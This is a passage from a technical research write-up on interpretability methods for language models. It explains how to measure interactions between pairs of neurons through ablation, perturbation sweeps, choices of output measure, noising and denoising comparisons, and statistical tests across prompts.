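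In other cases, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the spread between samples of the data. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units selected for their role in grammar. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were almost exactly zero in the five models and often clearly nonzero in GPT-2, which would explain most of this pattern.

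Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen "attention neurons", which are individual entries of the attention heads' outputs and not neurons in the sense used here. With half of them ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling with values from random characters, random tokens or generated text reduced it to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but this is a much harsher test than swapping values between similar prompts. Resampling is not always the most damaging option. When 90% of the units in RoBERTa were ablated, values from random tokens gave a lower prediction error than zero, mean or peak ablation.

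These comparisons all concern the effects of single components or fixed groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead compared pairwise interactions between early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a range of years. They took resampled values from a matched prompt whose start year ended in 01, and averaged over such prompts to get the means.

| Pair of MLP blocks | I, mean ablation | I, resample ablation |
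|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

The two methods agree on all six signs. Their values differ by at most about 10% for the larger interactions and by a third or more for the smaller ones. This agreement is reassuring, but the test is mild because both methods used the same reference prompts. Zero ablation might have given very different values.

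Resampling results depend heavily on the choice of reference prompt. On the Mary-and-John task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions between a head and the rest of the model were large when the replacement prompt used new names throughout, but almost disappeared when it only swapped the two names. One head ranked second in importance with new names, but would have ranked below 26th with swapped ones. This head helps detect that a name is repeated, which is still true after the names are swapped.

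### Small and large perturbations

A small shift measures curvature at the unperturbed state. Its main drawback is that the interaction I shrinks with the square of the shift while rounding errors stay the same size. Yavuz had to repeat the capital-city experiment in 32-bit precision because the 16-bit logits were too coarse to show the effects of single neurons.

Shifting neurons' values can change a model's output more than ablating them. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) perturbed individual dimensions of the word representations in M-BERT, a multilingual model. Setting the 50 dimensions most related to Spanish gender to zero produced errors on 1% of words. Shifting the same dimensions towards the opposite gender produced errors on 49%, and on 37% of words the model gave the right word in the wrong gender. The shifts were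 up to eight times the average difference between the genders, so this compares a large shift in a meaningful direction with an ablation that had little effect.

Trained models can be insensitive to small changes. In *Interim research report*, Stefan rotated the residual stream of GPT-2 small at an early layer in random directions at the last token. The output distribution barely changed until a real activation was rotated by about 40°, but it began to change immediately when the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Stefan calls the flat region an activation plateau and suggests that the model might be correcting small errors, but also warns that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on unusual inputs.

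*Activation plateaus*, a later project on GPT-2 Large, gradually moved the early residual stream from its value on one prompt to its value on another that differed only in the last token. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. For others, it changed fairly steadily. The plateaus were flatter and their edges sharper with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus, but they were almost unchanged in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

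These experiments moved the whole residual stream, by much more than one neuron usually would. But they suggest that a small shift could miss an interaction that appears only at the edge of a plateau, particularly for neurons in early layers. Suppose neurons i and j both push the stream in the same direction, and Y is 1 as long as the stream has moved less than 3 units in that direction and 0 beyond that.

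| Push from each neuron | D(i) | D(j) | D(i,j) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When only the size of the perturbation changes, the same two neurons look independent, then like an OR gate, then like an AND gate. So one can't estimate the interaction under full ablation by measuring it for a small shift and scaling up the result.

*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the regions in which a model's output stays stable appear to be much larger than the regions in which its MLPs behave linearly. A perturbation can therefore switch many later neurons on or off and still have little effect on the output, so the edge of a plateau is not just the point where one of these neurons switches.

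Ablating one neuron could also move the model off a plateau, so that the second neuron's effect is measured in a more sensitive state. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by combining learned features and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. If unusual ablated states also lack plateaus, some measured interactions will mostly reflect the model's general sensitivity in those states, not a relationship specific to the pair. Nobody seems to have tested this for pairs of neurons.

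A full sweep shows where in the range an interaction arises. With three values for each neuron (original, halfway and fully replaced), there are nine runs instead of four, and they divide the parallelogram into four smaller ones. The interactions of the smaller parallelograms add up to that of the large one, because the outputs at the shared corners cancel. Each contributes a quarter if the curvature is uniform, but if one contributes nearly everything, the pair has probably crossed a threshold in that part of the range.

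### The scale of the output

Suppose the log-odds of the right answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the total probability of all other answers) are 4, that removing either of two neurons lowers them by 2, and that removing both lowers them by 4. The effects on the log-odds add exactly, so I is zero. But the probability of the right answer falls from 0.982 to 0.881 when either neuron is removed, a loss of 0.101, and to 0.5 when both are removed, a loss of 0.482. Measured in probability, I is therefore about 0.28.

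Nothing about the neurons has changed. The function that turns log-odds into probabilities is nearly flat close to 1, so the first removal has little visible effect and the second has a lot. With a different starting point, the same two neurons give a different answer:

| Log-odds before removal | Probability with neither, one and both removed | I in log-odds | I in probability | I in log-probability |
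|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982, 0.881, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| 2 | 0.881, 0.500, 0.119 | 0 | 0 | +0.87 |
| 0 | 0.500, 0.119, 0.018 | 0 | −0.28 | +0.46 |

Suppose two neurons both support the right answer and have additive effects on its log-odds. If the output measure is the probability of the right answer, removing both neurons lowers it by more than the sum of their separate effects (a superadditive loss) when the model is confident, and by less (a subadditive loss) when it is unsure. Log-probability, a popular measure, always shows a superadditive loss for such a pair because it is a concave function of the log-odds.

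Accuracy is an even worse measure because it can make additive effects look like an interaction. If the logit difference is 4 and each removal subtracts 2.5, the model is still right after either removal but wrong after both, which is the pattern an OR gate would produce. Yavuz's *Lion King* experiment with Qwen3-1.7B shows how this can happen. Copying activations from a question about the film's main character into groups of neurons pushed the answer from "Scar" towards "Simba". The effect grew smoothly with the size of the group, but no group of fewer than four neurons changed the answer. Someone who recorded only the answer would conclude that three of these neurons do nothing and that the fourth is decisive.

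A logit difference avoids these distortions. The softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the logit difference is the logarithm of that ratio. It is also a linear function of the residual stream after the final normalisation. However, it ignores all other tokens, so it could miss a strong interaction between two neurons in promoting a third token.

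No scale for Y is uniquely correct. If ablating either neuron alone lowers Y, and ablating both lowers it more than ablating either one, some increasing function of Y will make the pair's losses add exactly on that prompt. So whether two neurons interact often depends on the scale, and the choice of scale needs a reason. But some interactions remain under any increasing function of Y. If ablating i lowers Y when j is intact and raises it when j is ablated, no such function can make the two effects equal. Nor can one remove the interaction in an ideal OR pair, where ablating either neuron alone causes no loss but ablating both does.

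### Why KL divergence misleads

KL divergence is useful for finding any change in the model's predictions, but it is a poor measure of interactions. It has its minimum, zero, at the unperturbed predictions, so it grows with the square of a small change. Let u and v be the changes in the vector of logits caused by the two perturbations, and suppose that they add perfectly. For small changes,

KL(u) ≈ ½ Var(u)

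KL(u + v) ≈ ½ Var(u) + ½ Var(v) + Cov(u, v)

where the variance and covariance are taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. Subtracting the single divergences leaves I ≈ Cov(u, v). If the two changes are equal, the joint divergence is four times each single one, and I is twice a single divergence. If they are opposite, they cancel, and I is negative. The result shows whether the two neurons push the predictions in similar directions, which is worth knowing but isn't an interaction.

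For example, when two tokens are equally likely, lowering the log-odds by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and lowering them by 0.2 gives 0.00499. A test based on KL would therefore show a joint loss about four times the single loss for two neurons whose effects on the log-odds add exactly.

Taking the square root does not solve the problem. Ordinary distances, such as the length of the change in the logits, err in the other direction: two additive changes at right angles have a combined length smaller than the sum of their lengths, so I comes out negative. The remedy is to compute the interaction before measuring its size, logit by logit, as Gong and colleagues do. For additive changes, this gives zero for every token, and the length of the resulting vector is then a fair measure of how far the pair departs from additivity. (Subtract the vector's average first, since adding the same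 number to every logit doesn't change the predictions.)

### Token positions

Yavuz lists perturbing only the last token as a limitation because the experiments cannot detect computation at earlier positions. The restriction is severe for interactions, since perturbing only the last position never changes the keys at earlier positions and so misses every interaction between those keys and the query.

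Perturbing neurons i and j at every position tests two groups of activations rather than a single pair. On a 20-token prompt, each group has 20 activations, so the result combines the interactions of 400 pairs, which can cancel. The losses from perturbing i or j alone also include interactions between that neuron's own activations at different positions.

Replacement values have to match the position too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a separate mean for each position in their year-completion prompts, which works because the prompts share a template. With prompts of different lengths, the tenth token might be a name in one and a comma in another, so averaging over them would give a meaningless value. Li and Janson note that using replacement values from matched prompts relies on the same alignment, which may be impossible for less artificial tasks.

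### Averaging over prompts

If a pair has an interaction of +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the average is zero. Using more prompts makes that average more precise but doesn't show that the interactions cancel out. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data on the Mary-and-John task, the effect of restoring a head's clean output in a corrupted run had a standard deviation across prompts larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of 26 heads. The confidence intervals for the means were still narrow because there were 1,000 pairs of prompts.

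Mean ablation can create this cancellation by itself. Let Y be the product of two independent activations, each equal to 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that both means are 1.

| Activations of i and j | I, mean ablation | I, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 and 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |

Y depends only on the interaction of these two neurons, but their average interaction under mean ablation is zero. Whenever the curvature is constant, the average interaction of a same-layer pair under mean ablation is minus the curvature times the covariance of the two activations. This average is zero for uncorrelated neurons, however strongly they interact. Resampling both neurons from the same random prompt doubles the covariance term, which is still zero if the neurons are uncorrelated. The solution is to examine the interaction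 on each prompt separately, or at least to group the prompts by whether each neuron is active.

Summing interactions over many pairs loses information in the same way. *Perturbation Probing* measured interactions for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B on 16 prompts. It summed the interactions over all pairs on each prompt and correlated the sums with what it calls the single-neuron deficit. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, and it concludes that the interactions are noisy and do not add up to a coherent correction. That may justify using additive scores to rank neurons, but it does not show that particular pairs are additive, because large positive and negative interactions could cancel in the sum.

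Dividing each loss by the unperturbed logit difference makes prompts easier to compare, but it gives a large weight in the average to prompts where that difference is close to zero. Yavuz's two-hop experiments include only questions where the difference is at least 1.

### A reasonable default

For most pairs of neurons, a good starting point is to replace both activations with their values on the same matched prompt, at the positions where the neurons are thought to act, and to measure the logit difference between the right answer and a specific wrong one. Both values then really occur in the model and are consistent with each other, and the damage is probably close to the minimum, judging by Li and Janson's results for larger components. The matched prompt determines which information is removed, so it should change the information under study and as little else as possible. It is best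 to repeat the test with several such prompts. If no matched prompts exist, the next best choice is the mean at the same position over similar prompts. For neurons in different layers, the result will still include the chain term, so the extra run that holds the later neuron fixed is still needed.

Five checks are worth running alongside it:

- *Zero ablation.* If the interaction appears only here, it may involve a constant signal like the one in Yavuz's capital-city neurons.
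- *Half-size perturbations.* Add the five runs that complete the three-by-three grid. Very uneven contributions suggest a threshold, and the interaction may then change sign with a slightly different perturbation.
- *All logits.* Compute the vector of interactions over the whole vocabulary, in case the pair acts on tokens that the logit difference ignores.
- *All positions.* Perturb both neurons throughout the prompt. A large change in I means that the chosen positions left something out.
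- *Individual prompts.* Plot I for every prompt, with the three losses behind it, before taking an average.

When two perturbations give different results, the difference is often informative. For example, if a pair of neurons interacts under zero ablation but not under matched replacement, this suggests that the pair depends on something the original and replacement prompts share, such as the format of the question.

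## What single-neuron tests measure and what they miss

Testing neurons one at a time takes far fewer runs than testing them in pairs, so most experiments start there. Even so, ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons once takes that many runs for every prompt, so researchers often use gradient estimates, which take less compute, to decide which neurons to test.

### The procedure

A thorough single-neuron test sweeps one neuron through a range of values and lets the rest of the model change in response.

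1. Run the model on the prompt and record Y, all the logits and the activations of all neurons.
2. Choose values that cover the neuron's normal range on similar prompts, and include the replacement value planned for any later pairwise test.
3. Set the neuron to one of these values at the chosen token positions, let the model compute everything after it, and record the same quantities again.
4. Repeat for the remaining values, then restore the neuron and go on to the next one.

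Testing n neurons at k values each takes nk + 1 runs per prompt. For each neuron, this gives a curve of Y against its activation and a similar curve for the response of every later neuron. An ordinary ablation gives only one point on each curve besides the starting point.

### What a sweep shows

The curve gives the loss D(i) at each replacement value, and its shape shows how the neuron's effect depends on its activation. An exploratory forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, varied the activation of a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B while the model completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and measured the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "the". Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the activation raised this difference slightly, by about 0.1 to 0.15. Setting the activation to zero, or shifting it far in either direction, lowered the difference sharply. The neuron's activation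 is strongly negative at this token, so setting it to zero is a large positive shift. Ablation alone would not have shown that a smaller shift in the same direction raises the difference.

The result also depended on the competing token. Ablating the neuron reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 but increased its lead over "Sacramento". This result comes from one prompt and one neuron, but it is a good reason to record all the logits.

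A bend in the curve means that some later part of the model responds nonlinearly to the direction in which the neuron writes. This can be enough to predict an interaction. Suppose neuron j is in the same layer as i, acts at the same token position and has the same output direction. Moving the residual stream with i or with j then has exactly the same consequences, and only the total distance matters. If g(s) is the value of Y after the stream has moved a distance s in that direction, and the two perturbations move it by s_i and s_j, then

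I(i,j) = g(s_i) + g(s_j) − g(s_i + s_j) − g(0)

A sweep of i up to s_i + s_j gives all four values without perturbing j. The prediction gets worse as the two output directions diverge, because the sweep measures movement only along i's output direction.

The recorded activations show which later neurons i drives, but changing i also changes the normalisation scale, which shifts almost every later neuron slightly. Comparing the responses with those to a similar perturbation of a random neuron helps account for this. A later neuron can also respond strongly without affecting Y. Multiplying its response by the slope of Y in that neuron's own sweep shows whether the response matters.

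If everything after i is linear, this product is the chain term. In the earlier example of a linear network, it is −2 × 3 = −6, the whole interaction. So two single-neuron sweeps can predict some interactions between layers if the experimenter recorded the later neuron's response.

### Why sweeps cannot rule out an interaction

Now take two neurons that don't affect each other's activations, such as two in the same layer. Let F(x, y) be the output when i has activation x and j has activation y, and let (a, b) be their activations in the unperturbed run. Sweeping i measures F(x, b) for many values of x, and sweeping j measures F(a, y) for many values of y. We can always write

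F(x, y) = F(x, b) + F(a, y) − F(a, b) + R(x, y)

where R is whatever the two sweeps leave unexplained. Putting x = a into this equation gives R(a, y) = 0, and putting y = b into it gives R(x, b) = 0. R therefore vanishes whenever either neuron keeps its original value, which is the case in every run of both sweeps.

So we could replace R with c(x − a)(y − b), for any number c, without changing any measurement in either sweep. But the interaction I equals −R at the two replacement values. The sweeps are therefore compatible with any value of I, positive or negative, however finely we sample them.

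For example, let f(x, y) = (x − 1)(y − 1), and start from x = y = 1, where f is 0. Changing only one variable leaves the other factor at zero, so f stays at 0 for every value of that variable. Both sweeps are flat, as they would be if f were zero everywhere. But setting both x and y to zero gives (−1)(−1) = 1. If f is the output measure, the single losses are 0, the joint loss is −1 and I = −1.

Gradients at the starting point are also zero, so a gradient estimate of single effects would fail in the same way. Recording later neurons doesn't help either, because the same argument applies with a later neuron's activation in place of Y. The argument doesn't hold only if i drives j. Sweeping i then moves j away from its original value, which is why single sweeps can detect chain terms.

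The limit applies to sweeps from a single starting state. From x = 1 and y = 0, sweeping x gives f = 1 − x, which is no longer flat. Perturbing j before sweeping i provides a second starting state, but that is already a pairwise test. Using a different prompt also provides one, but it changes many neurons at once, so if i's curve changes, we can't tell which of them is responsible.

### Silent neurons and cancelling effects

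An AND gate with both inputs off works like the example above. Switching on either input alone has no effect, but switching on both produces the output. Two neurons that interact only in French text, say, could have flat sweeps on every English prompt.

In most of their tests on M-BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 dimensions of a word's representation to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. Yet shifting only 50 dimensions by a large amount could cause errors on almost half of the words. They tested dimensions of the representation rather than MLP neurons, but for neurons too, finding no effect from ablation probably doesn't show that the model never uses the neuron.

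An active, influential neuron can also have a flat curve if its effects on Y cancel. It might raise the logits of the right and wrong answers equally, which would show up in the record of all logits. Or it might raise Y directly and lower it by the same amount through a later neuron.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early paper on self-repair, uses a toy model to distinguish the second case from true compensation. A component x carries a signal u, a later component f responds to it, and the output is x + f. In "erasure", f = −x, so the output is always zero. In "self-repair", f is zero as long as x equals u, and becomes u if x takes any other value. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases. With u = 1, all four runs of a pairwise test look like this:

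| | Neither removed | x removed | f removed | Both removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Erasure and self-repair give the same interaction I, so the single-neuron tests are more informative here than I. Removing f raises the output under erasure and has no effect under self-repair. Removing x changes f from −1 to 0 under erasure and from 0 to 1 under self-repair. Sweeping x changes f linearly under erasure, whereas under self-repair f jumps as soon as x leaves its original value.

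### Is self-repair a switch or a standing opposition?

Studies in 2023 and 2024 mostly found self-repair by ablating a component and looking for later components that changed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion, because both patterns can fit the same two measurements, one with the ablation and one without.

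Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is the second kind. In their account, later components already oppose a signal in the unperturbed model, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite truth value. They measured the difference between the average logits of the right and wrong answer tokens.

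In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons in steps from their original activations towards their activations on the partner statement. At each step, they measured a later component's contribution by giving it the activation it had on the partner statement when the core neurons were moved correspondingly in that run. Unlike a single-neuron sweep, this test also perturbs the later component.

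They tested 81 later components, a mixture of MLP neurons, single entries of attention heads' outputs and directions computed from the weight matrices. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the core signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal (they call these "counterweights") and 16 passed it on. One neuron's contribution to the verdict in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as they pushed the core neurons towards the opposite value and beyond.

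The responses were close to straight lines. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two steps in between fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This looks much more like erasure than like a backup that switches on. However, because the two extra steps fell between the fitted ones, they don't rule out other smooth curves, and the responses levelled off once the core signal had gone past its opposite value.

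A linear network would also produce straight lines, so many of these interactions could be chain terms, with a positive I for counterweights and a negative I for components that pass the signal on. If so, sweeping the core neurons and recording the later ones would reveal these interactions without a pairwise test. We can't infer from the study how common counterweights are in general, because it included only components whose output directions promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

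Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked for it. Rushing and Nanda estimated about 30% for attention heads, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they concern different units and different measures of compensation.

I doubt that standing opposition is the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Other heads, which normally suppress copied tokens, did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. This fits standing opposition, because those heads had less to oppose. But the contribution of backup heads also grew. A related test removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads then barely responded, so losing this direct input could not explain their response to the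 full ablation. Knowing which later components respond to a perturbation therefore doesn't show how its effects reached them.

### Dormant backups

A backup can cause single-neuron tests to underestimate both itself and the primary component. The primary component seems unimportant because the backup makes up for its loss, and the backup seems unimportant because the primary component is still working. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score calculated from these three numbers can distinguish the two.

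Gong and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice, using the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Three name-writing heads have eight known backups among the other 141 heads. They ranked these 141 by the effect of ablating each one alone, and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. This probability was 0.603, where 0.5 is chance. The best gradient-based ranking in the unperturbed model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the three name-writing heads were removed reached 0.941.

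An older method did slightly better still, at 0.971, without ablating any backups. It removes the three name-writing heads and records how much each remaining head changes its direct contribution to the two names. Recording later responses is again useful, but the experimenter has to know which components to remove and which output to watch. The method also works only if the backup's own output changes. In an OR gate made of a later neuron with a threshold, neither input changes when the other is removed, so there is no response to record.

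Ablating a group of components can have a large effect, and ablating each one alone a small effect, even when none of them acts as a backup for another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. Ablating a group of 21 attention heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed many answers. For 85.5% of those answers, ablating any one head alone didn't change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. But single ablations did lower the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. As with accuracy in the previous section, many small contributions that simply add could produce the same result.

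### A group of six neurons

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., Goodfire, 2026) provides better evidence for interactions between MLP neurons. It studies "communities", groups of neurons that often influence the same predictions. One community in Llama-3.1-8B has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Setting all six to zero at the last token strongly changed the predictions on random prompts ending in "an", with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

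To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations on 100 prompts. They first ablated the other MLP neurons in these six layers, except for four that are influential on a large share of all prompts. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. L14:11888 means neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Community neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
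|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| All except L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Someone who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The strongest, L14:11888, restores most of the prediction when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full group has almost no effect. L5:3846 and L12:14182 can largely replace it, since keeping only these two gives a divergence of about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally but are partly interchangeable.

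As explained earlier, two small, equal changes to the logits that simply add give about four times the KL divergence of one. Removing either neuron in the pair raises the divergence by at most 0.01 from its baseline of 0.06, so if the effects simply added, removing both should raise it by about 0.04, but it rises by 0.59. This is only a rough check, because the baseline predictions already differ from the intact model's, and a removal could partly undo that difference while changing the logits a lot. Still, the gap is large enough that I expect an interaction in the logits as well.

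It is less clear how the six neurons behave in the intact model, where other neurons in their layers might provide further backup or depend on the missing neuron. Shilov and colleagues also chose the 100 prompts because the community was necessary and sufficient on them. This makes the community easier to study but leaves out prompts where it works less well.

Some communities depend much more on one neuron than on the others. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps copy information from earlier in the text, such as the name of a file. Under the same conditions, with most other MLP neurons in the relevant layers ablated, removing L23:6134 alone raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A single-neuron test would find this neuron immediately, but it wouldn't show whether the other six contribute independently or only through L23:6134.

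### Comparing noising and denoising

The effect of L14:11888 depends on which other neurons in its community are present. Removing it from the full community raises the divergence by at most 0.01, while adding it to the empty community lowers the divergence by 3.88. A difference like this shows that the neuron interacts with the rest of the community, even if we never test it with a particular partner.

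Noising and denoising apply this idea to the whole model. They need two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it doesn't. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the component its activation from the clean prompt. The amount by which noising weakens the behaviour measures what the component contributes when everything else is clean, and the amount by which denoising restores it measures what the component contributes when everything else is corrupted.

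If the two effects differ, the component interacts with the rest of the model. To see this, treat "everything else" as the second unit in a pairwise test. Perturbing both units gives the corrupted run, and perturbing only the rest gives the denoising run. The definition of I then becomes

I(component, rest) = gain from denoising − loss from noising

All components share the clean and corrupted runs, so the comparison needs only two more runs per component. It works the same way for an MLP neuron as for an attention head.

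Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary-and-John task. The corrupted prompts used new names and didn't repeat any of them. These are the average results for some of the heads, in units of logit difference (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9):

| Head | Role | Loss from noising | Gain from denoising | I(head, rest) |
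|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Writes the correct name | 0.294 | 2.575 | +2.281 |
| L9H6 | Writes the correct name | −0.473 | 1.085 | +1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | −1.062 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the correct name's lead | −1.249 | −1.614 | −0.365 |
| L11H2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.359 | −0.361 | −0.002 |

L9H9 contributes almost nine times as much when the rest of the model is corrupted as when it is clean. It is the most important head under denoising but ranks only 12th under noising. Corrupting L9H6 in a clean run even slightly improves the model's performance. Four backup heads that resemble these two fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising.

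Denoising misses different heads. L5H5 helps detect that a name occurs twice, so restoring its output has almost no effect when the other heads are processing a prompt with no repeated name, even though corrupting it in a clean run causes a drop of 1.082. Nine heads, including L5H5, help detect repetition in this way. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. Neither method gives a reliable ranking by itself, and averaging the two would hide why they differ.

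Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this quantity INT and give it the opposite sign, so INT is −2.281 for L9H9. Their measure for pairs of components, xINT, has the same sign as I.

They also compared the two methods' full rankings of attention heads. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings agree exactly.

| Task and model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
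| Mary and John with the names swapped, GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John with new names, GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John with new names, GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement is highest when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, as in the subject–verb task, where they differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. Similar prompts produce small perturbations, and by the earlier curvature bound, small perturbations can produce only small interactions. A correlation near 1 may therefore be due more to the choice of prompts than to additivity in the model.

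A large gap between noising and denoising is a good reason to look for a component's partners, but it doesn't identify them. The gap combines the component's pairwise and higher-order interactions with every other component and with the prompt itself. These interactions can cancel, so a small gap is not enough to exclude a neuron from pairwise tests. For example, L11H2 has a gap of almost zero, yet its effect changes from harmful to helpful once the three name-writing heads have been ablated.

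## Running a pairwise test and separating interactions from noise

Perturbing two neurons in the same run measures their joint effect, which single-neuron sweeps leave out. Interaction scores are simple to collect, but the main difficulty is telling real interactions from noise, because a search over thousands of pairs will produce some large scores by chance.

### The procedure

1. Choose the m neurons, the prompts, the token positions, the replacement values and the output measure Y before looking at any results. Decide too how small an interaction would be too small to care about, and set some prompts aside for a later check.
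2. Run the unperturbed model once on each prompt. Record Y and the neurons' activations.
3. Perturb each neuron alone and record Y.
4. Perturb each pair together and record Y.
5. Compute I for every pair on every prompt, and keep the three losses behind it.
6. For each pair, summarise the mean of I, its spread across prompts and the share of prompts on which it is positive.
7. Test the pairs that stand out on the reserved prompts, run the controls described below, and map the survivors over a grid of perturbation strengths.

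All pairs share the unperturbed run and the single-neuron runs, so testing every pair among m neurons takes 1 + m + m(m−1)/2 runs per prompt. For 100 neurons, that is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 runs. The table gives figures for testing without a shortlist, assuming an optimistic 1,000 runs per second.

| Neurons | Pairs | Time per prompt | Pairs below p = 0.001 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 5 seconds | 5 |
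| 36,864 (GPT-2 small) | 679 million | 8 days | 679,000 |
| 458,752 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 105 billion | 3.3 years | 105 million |

A full pairwise search of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts would take more than 600 years. A perturbation changes nothing before its own layer, so each run can start from a stored copy of the residual stream at the earlier neuron's layer. This only shortens each run, and a full search is still impractical for all but the smallest models, so in practice experimenters test a shortlist.

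### Averaging over prompts

All four runs behind a value of I use the same prompt, so it is best to compute I prompt by prompt and average afterwards. Differences in how well the model does on each prompt then largely cancel. If I has mean Ī and standard deviation s over n prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean is

Ī ± 1.96 s/√n

With few prompts, the multiplier should come from the t distribution. For six prompts it is 2.57.

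Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this formula to whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. On 1,000 prompt pairs under mean ablation, the interaction was +0.216 ± 0.013 between MLP1 and MLP2, and −0.039 ± 0.011 between MLP1 and MLP3. These intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.21 and 0.18. With ten prompt pairs, the first interaction would probably still have been visible, but the second would have had an interval of about ±0.13, too wide to distinguish it from zero. Narrowing that interval to ±0.04, about the size of the effect, takes about 80 prompt pairs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers who search for circuits (the parts of a model that produce a behaviour) seldom report uncertainty estimates.

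The formula treats prompts as independent, but prompts built from the same template are not. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for the most important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. The resulting circuits fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, patching a circuit found on another prompt should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They studied connections between components, but there is no obvious reason why pairs of neurons should be more stable. Five hundred prompts from one template therefore give a precise estimate for that template but little information about other templates. Averaging I within each template and treating the templates as the data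 points gives a more realistic interval.

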